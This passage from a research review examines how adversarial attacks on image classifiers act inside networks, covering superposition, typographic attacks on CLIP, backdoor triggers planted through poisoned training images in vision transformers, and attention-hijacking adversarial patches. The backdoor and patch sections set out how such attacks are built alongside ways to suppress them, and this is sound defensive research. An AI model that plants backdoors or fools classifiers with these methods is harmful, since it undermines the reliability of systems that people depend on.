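Both attacks follow the same formula in the same network. The first changes the ox inputs most and the second the compass inputs, though neither class is the true label or the target in its attack. A researcher who looked only for the most affected inputs would find a different set each time and might conclude that the attacks had nothing in common.

In a deep network, the neurons that carry an attack depend on the photograph as well as the true and target labels, because the photograph determines which neurons are active and can pass the perturbation on. Rathi and Yu's results in GoogLeNet would be consistent with a common mechanism whose components vary with these three factors. This is an inference, since neither study of superposition traced attacks through individual neurons in a deep network like GoogLeNet.

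GoogLeNet also differs from the transformers with tight bottlenecks because it computes 1,000 logits from 1,024 numbers, so it has room to keep every class direction at right angles to the others. If superposition explains its errors, either the overlap must arise in earlier layers or the network must use far fewer than 1,024 dimensions in practice.

The last layer would be a good place to start testing the inference. If an attack moves h along w_t − w_s, the patch effect of each of the last 1,024 filters should be proportional to

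(w_t,i − w_s,i)²,

where w_t,i and w_s,i are the weights from filter i to the target and the true label. Researchers could calculate these values before running any attack, then compare them with measured patch effects. They could also check whether attacks with the same true label and target share more neurons than attacks with only one label in common.

Success in that test would show that the labels determine which neurons matter, but not that superposition is the reason, because the formula also holds when class directions don't overlap. Testing superposition would require training copies of one classifier with different amounts of overlap, for example by keeping some class directions at right angles. If superposition causes the variation, attacks on the copies with less overlap should involve fewer neurons unrelated to either label.

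### Rival explanations

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial images exploit non-robust features, patterns that help predict the right label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. People don't notice these patterns, but training a classifier only for accuracy encourages it to use them. The main evidence is that a new network trained on attacked images labelled with the attacks' targets learns to classify ordinary images, as Park and colleagues' networks did.

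This account also predicts that different attacks will use different neurons, since the faint patterns that suggest an ox are presumably not the ones that suggest a compass. Variation between images therefore can't be used to distinguish non-robust features from superposition. Adding dimensions to a network should distinguish them, because it should reduce vulnerability caused by overlap but not vulnerability caused by useful but fragile patterns in the data. In the vision transformers, widening the bottleneck left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. That fits non-robust features, but it also fits superposition in the layers before the bottleneck.

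Later work has questioned how much non-robust features explain. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that fool a network but contain nothing that helps a new network learn the target class, so some adversarial images don't depend on useful patterns. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels than to ordinary classifiers. These features may be more like shortcuts suited to one kind of training than general properties of the data.

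The two accounts may be partly compatible. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is robust or fragile depends on how the network stores it. A feature is easy to exploit if it overlaps with the directions that decide the label, and hard to exploit if it is at right angles to them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn useful features from perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of features that the original network uses.

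The superposition account includes Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many small changes add up in a nearly linear network. Stevinson and colleagues add that overlap determines which changes matter. In their toy experiment, a linear network without superposition was almost impossible to fool. But the right label in that task depends on comparing sums, so a change large enough to alter the network's answer usually alters the right answer as well. With photographs, a change can alter the network's answer without altering the right one, so linearity may be enough to make an image classifier vulnerable.

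Explanations based on the shape of decision boundaries, including their curvature, don't specify which neurons an attack acts through, so they could be correct under either account. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that overlapping features help determine which way the boundaries face. They also expect attacks to activate combinations of features that ordinary images don't, which would fit the unusual activation paths that Qiu and colleagues detected.

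### Are neurons really mixtures of unrelated features?

The superposition account became popular partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as the neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for both cats and cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. His argument bears directly on Rathi and Yu's results because InceptionV1 and GoogLeNet are the same network.

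According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata also re-examined a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. If the network stored the car feature there in superposition, later neurons should have recovered it from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata found none that did.

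The original network's late layers are still hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in its design. After Cammarata retrained it with newer design features, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, not for combinations of unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars, while a larger network had several for different kinds.

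The early layers of the same network provide contrary evidence. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to find curve detectors that weren't apparent from individual neurons and to split some mixed neurons into more specific features. Some researchers also reject Cammarata's broader conclusions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

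Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. The table lists the main findings.

| Study | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Most neurons have one role or one that clearly dominates |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

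Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, still found some neurons with several unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. An effect can therefore be spread across many neurons even when each one is understandable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing activations with neurons takes no more active units than describing them with SAE features.

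These findings don't rule out interference in image classifiers. "Car" and "truck" may both rely on a neuron that responds only to wheels, so their class directions can overlap even if every neuron has one clear meaning. An attack towards "car" would then also tend to raise the logit for "truck". Conversely, the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways neurons can have several meanings without superposition.

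If Cammarata is right, attacks could still act through different neurons on different images, because the network uses different detectors to recognize a hat than a zebra. Researchers could test how much mixed neurons matter by repeating the patching experiment on the original and retrained versions of InceptionV1. If the most important neuron still varied as much from image to image in the retrained network, where nearly all the late neurons have one clear meaning, mixed neurons couldn't be the main reason for the variation.

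The evidence for understandable neurons also comes mostly from strong activations, whereas an attack that relies on interference can use many weak ones. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main part of their model, and its prediction error on text rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 language models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, for each word or word fragment. Weak activations that hardly affect the output on ordinary inputs could still change it greatly when an attacker makes them all push towards the same wrong label.

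## Which attacks on image models do run through a reusable component?

Typographic attacks and backdoor attacks run through reusable components. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on or near an object. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a network's training images so that a chosen pattern later triggers a chosen label. For both, researchers have used one set of images to find components, then undone much of the attack on other images by suppressing those components. Adversarial patches, small visible squares of calculated pixels, seem to exploit a common weakness in how vision transformers use attention, but nobody in the main studies has traced them to particular attention heads. The typographic and backdoor results show that a search can find a shared component when a network has one.

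### Written words

CLIP matches pictures with captions, using one network for pictures and another for captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a caption for each label, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and picks the label whose caption is closest. Because captions often repeat words that appear in pictures, CLIP has learned to recognize written words, and a note with the word "tiger" on it can make CLIP label almost anything a tiger.

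In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues looked for the features that written words activate. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, then compared each feature's average activation on ImageNet images with and without added text. They selected the features that were more active with text by at least a set margin, along with others that pointed in similar directions. They then switched off these 495 features, about 1% of the total, for every image.

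They tuned the selection on ImageNet pictures and tested it on three other collections, in which the misleading words are on real sticky notes. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on the largest collection, from 63% to 67% on a collection of 110 pictures, and from 54% to 79% on a collection of 180. The second gain amounts to only four or five pictures, but the third amounts to about 45. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points.

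Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked instead for attention heads that copy text into the class token. They first trained simple classifiers to predict the written word and the object from that token at each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word rose abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added information about the word and MLPs tended to reduce it, so the researchers focused on attention heads.

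1. Add text along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs. For each head, measure what share of the class token's attention to the picture goes to the text.
2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Switch off the top head's contribution to the class token. Keep it off if accuracy on pictures with misleading words improves.
4. Continue down the list. Stop before accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that don't help.

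In the smallest of five CLIP models, the method selected 8 of 144 attention heads. Switching them off raised accuracy from 46.9% to 66.8% on ImageNet pictures with misleading words, and from 74.4% to 75.0% on ordinary pictures. Across the five models, the method recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the words.

Hufe and colleagues selected the heads using printed words on ImageNet training pictures, but switching them off also helped with new pictures and new words. In the second-smallest model, it raised accuracy on 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes from 54.4% to 71.0%. The same heads carry the attack whichever word the attacker writes, so they are shared across target labels as well as images, which is the stronger kind of universality.

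Hufe and colleagues also adjusted the selected heads without switching them off. Each head divides the class token's attention between the picture and the class token itself. Forcing the heads to attend less to the picture weakened the attacks, and forcing them to attend more made the attacks stronger.

These heads are part of CLIP's ordinary ability to read. The head with the highest score also attended more to unattacked pictures that contained watermarks or copyright tags. Switching off the eight heads in the smallest model lowered its accuracy on a word-recognition test from 55.5% to 25.0%.

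Comparing the effect of blurring the text with that of switching off the heads gives a rough idea of how much of the attack depends on the heads. In the smallest model, blurring raised accuracy to 68.5%, only slightly more than the 66.8% from switching off the heads. In a much larger model, blurring raised it to 79.6% and switching off the heads only to 68.8%, so the text must also affect that model by other routes.

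Hufe and colleagues say they can't test adaptive attacks because gradients don't pass through the choice of a word. But an attacker doesn't need gradients to try many words, fonts and sizes on the altered network and keep whatever works.

### Connections that carry a word

*Seeing Through Circuits* traces typographic attacks through the connections between attention heads and MLPs. It adapts ACDC to vision transformers, using pairs of images with and without a given word, so it keeps the connections that carry that word.

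To suppress a circuit, the researchers compute a direction v for each component in it, by averaging the difference between its scaled activations with and without the word. They then change the component's output h to

h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖².

c measures how far the output points along v, and α sets the strength of the correction. An output that points away from v stays as it is. The table gives average results for 13 words that often fooled CLIP.

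| Type of text | Attack success | Accuracy with misleading text | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose α to cut attack success by 90%, so the large fall in the first column is partly a result of that choice. The more informative result is that accuracy fell only slightly, except with words around the border. Applying the same correction to an equal number of connections outside the circuit didn't have this effect. The researchers evaluated the circuits on random batches of pictures but don't describe a separate test set. They also found circuits for each word separately and don't report how much those circuits overlap, so this study is stronger evidence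 that circuits are shared across pictures than across target labels.

Corrections in early layers were often enough to stop the attacks, although the attention heads that Hufe and colleagues identified were in the second half of the network. Both results make sense if early layers recognise the letters where they appear in the picture and later heads copy the word to the class token.

### Backdoors

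An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to a small share of the training images and changing their labels to a target label. The trained network behaves normally on images without the trigger but gives the target label to any image with it. The trigger may be a visible square, a faint cartoon blended into the whole image, or a slight warping that is hard to notice.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether one direction in activation space carries the effect. For n training images, let x be an image's activations at some layer and x* its activations at the same layer after the trigger is present. The backdoor direction is the average change:

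r = (1/n) · Σ (x* − x).

They then tested the direction on other images in three ways. They added r to the activations of clean images, subtracted it from those of images with the trigger, and removed it from the network's weights. For the last test, they scaled r to length 1 and replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the main vectors with

W − r rᵀ W,

which leaves those layers unable to write anything along r. The table gives averages for 33 vision transformers in which the trigger originally worked more than 90% of the time.

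| Images and intervention | Given the attacker's label | Given the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, no intervention | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Trigger, r removed from the weights | 6.7% | 64.7% |
| Trigger, r subtracted from all vectors | | 53.8% |
| Trigger, r subtracted from the class token only | | 21.3% |
| No trigger, r added to all vectors | 93.7% | |
| No trigger, r added to the class token only | 67.6% | |

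Adding the direction activates the backdoor nearly as well as the trigger does, and removing the direction from the weights nearly always disables the backdoor. After removal, the network still mislabels many images that contain the trigger, perhaps because the trigger distorts them. Accuracy on clean images falls only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

The CIFAR-10 results are evidence that r is not just the network's ordinary direction for the target label, which it might be because all the backdoors in a given network aim at one label. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so losing the target label completely would lower clean accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, but removing r lowered it by only 1.5. On the two datasets with 100 and 200 labels, removing r lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 0.3 points, about as much as losing one label would, so those results can't rule out that r is the ordinary label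 direction.

Removing the direction cut the attack success rate to below 5% in every case except one, a faint cartoon mixed into CIFAR-100 images, where the backdoor kept working. Subtracting r from the class token alone was unreliable, though Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the strength. They need images with and without the trigger to compute r, so they can use the method to explain a known backdoor but not to defend against an unknown one. They also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, which worked for some subtle triggers but not for visible squares.

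### Adversarial patches and attention

An attacker who uses a patch can set the pixels in one small area to any value but can't change the rest of the picture. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes such patches as hijacking attention in vision transformers. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. The weight that vector i gives to vector j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

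where q is a query, k is a key and d is their length in numbers. The head then updates each vector with the values of all the others, multiplied by these weights. If the patch's key closely matches every query, the patch's value can drown out the rest of the picture.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared a vision transformer with a ResNet-50 trained the same way. A 16-by-16-pixel patch, 0.5% of the picture, fooled the transformer on 61.5% of images and the ResNet on 30.6%. Attention maps showed more of the transformer's attention on the patch. Spreading the attention weights more evenly made the transformer harder to fool. Two other models were about as hard to fool as the ResNet: a network that cuts images into squares but has no attention, and a transformer whose heads attend only within small regions.

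Attention therefore seems to explain much of the transformer's extra vulnerability, but patches also work on the ResNet, which has no attention. Even on the transformer, the patch is far from capturing all of the attention. When Gu and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affected the output, the most influential pixel lay inside the patch in fewer than one in ten cases. In their example images, most of the attention stayed on the object.

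Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* why ordinary patches may make little use of attention. PGD follows gradients, and in the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD therefore mostly changes what the patch contributes and does little to increase the attention it gets. To increase that attention, they added a loss term that rewards a close match between the patch's key and the queries.

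On one version of ViT-Base, an ordinary PGD patch lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5%, and a patch that also targeted the class token's attention lowered it to 2.6%. On another transformer, the ordinary patch lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 36.0%, and the patch that also targeted attention lowered it to 33.7%. Targeting attention can make a patch much stronger, but the ordinary patch caused most of the accuracy loss on both models.

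Attacking attention alone was sometimes enough to disrupt DETR, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. Lovisotto and colleagues made patches that targeted only the first attention layer, ignoring the network's output. In one version of DETR, these patches lowered the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, while ordinary patches of the same size lowered it to 31.8. In another version, the smallest attention-only patches did no better than ordinary ones.

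Neither study identifies a reusable head. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted all heads at once in the classifiers because they couldn't tell beforehand which would be most vulnerable. Both studies also made a new patch for each image, and Gu and colleagues found that their patches hardly worked on other images. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) presents a patch that works on many images and produces a chosen label wherever it appears in the picture, but this success doesn't reveal which heads the patch uses.

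Measuring attention can't settle this either. In *DRIFT* (2026), a patch covering 3.5% of a robot's camera image received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" in the robot's instructions, compared with 1.7% for the same area without the patch. But *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to what causes a network's output, and recommends switching heads off instead. For patches, an experimenter could restore each head's attention weights from the unpatched image while keeping the values from the patched one. If restoring the weights of the same few heads corrected the label on many images, those heads would be a shared component.

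### Shared content, shared training and fresh searches

One explanation for the contrast with PGD is that typographic attacks and backdoors reuse a component because each relies on a feature that recurs across images. Every typographic attack contains writing, and CLIP has attention heads for reading. Backdoor training teaches the network to link the trigger to one label on every picture, and a single direction is an efficient way to do that. PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image from that image's gradients, so nothing in the method favours the neurons used for earlier images.

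Some backdoor attacks run through a shared component even though their triggers have no fixed pattern. The warping trigger changes different pixels in each picture, yet removing one direction disables it. Shared training can evidently produce such a component.

Adding the same content to every image doesn't guarantee that an attack runs through a reusable component. The cartoon trigger is the same in every picture, and the network learned it in training, but removing one direction didn't disable it on CIFAR-100. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that because the cartoon covers the whole picture, the network has to detect a different part of it in each square. Universal perturbations also add the same pattern to every image, but it is still unknown whether they act through the same neurons each time.

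PGD can also use a shared component if the network has a convenient one. Karayalçin and colleagues ran PGD on clean images in networks with backdoors, then compared the resulting change in the class token with the backdoor direction. For the warping trigger and another subtle one, attacked images that ended up with the backdoor's label moved further along the backdoor direction in the middle layers than other attacked images did. For a visible square, this difference appeared only in the last layers, probably because PGD can't reproduce a conspicuous trigger within its size limit.

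With the warping trigger on CIFAR-100, only 2% to 4% of attacked images received the backdoor's label, compared with the 1% expected if wrong labels were evenly spread. The effect was broader when PGD started from images that already contained a trigger. About 20% to 50% of these went back to their true label. In late layers, the attack usually moved the class token against the backdoor direction, even when the true label didn't return. These comparisons of activations don't prove that PGD needs the direction. Running PGD again after removing the direction from the weights would test that.

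An attacker can also target a shared mechanism. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) introduces an imperceptible perturbation, with no patch, that directly disturbs the attention weights of object detectors. So small perturbations can act through attention if the attacker's loss rewards it. Whether an attack on attention works also depends on the network's design. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that patches designed to capture all the attention fail on transformers in which each query attends to only a few positions, because no single key is available to every query.

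Differences in method may also partly explain the contrast. The studies of words and backdoors averaged over many images to find heads, features or directions, which favours whatever the images have in common. Rathi and Yu searched for neurons in a convolutional network one image at a time, which favours whatever is special about each image. The choice of unit can matter too. When Joseph and colleagues tried to stop CLIP from using blonde hair to judge a person's gender, switching off selected SAE features raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%, while switching off neurons selected the same way hardly helped.

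A fairer comparison would apply the backdoor method to PGD in the same vision transformer. Researchers could average the change in activations over many PGD attacks aimed at one label, remove that direction from the weights, and run PGD again on new images. Repeating this with attacks aimed at many labels would distinguish a direction that all attacks share from the ordinary direction for one target label.
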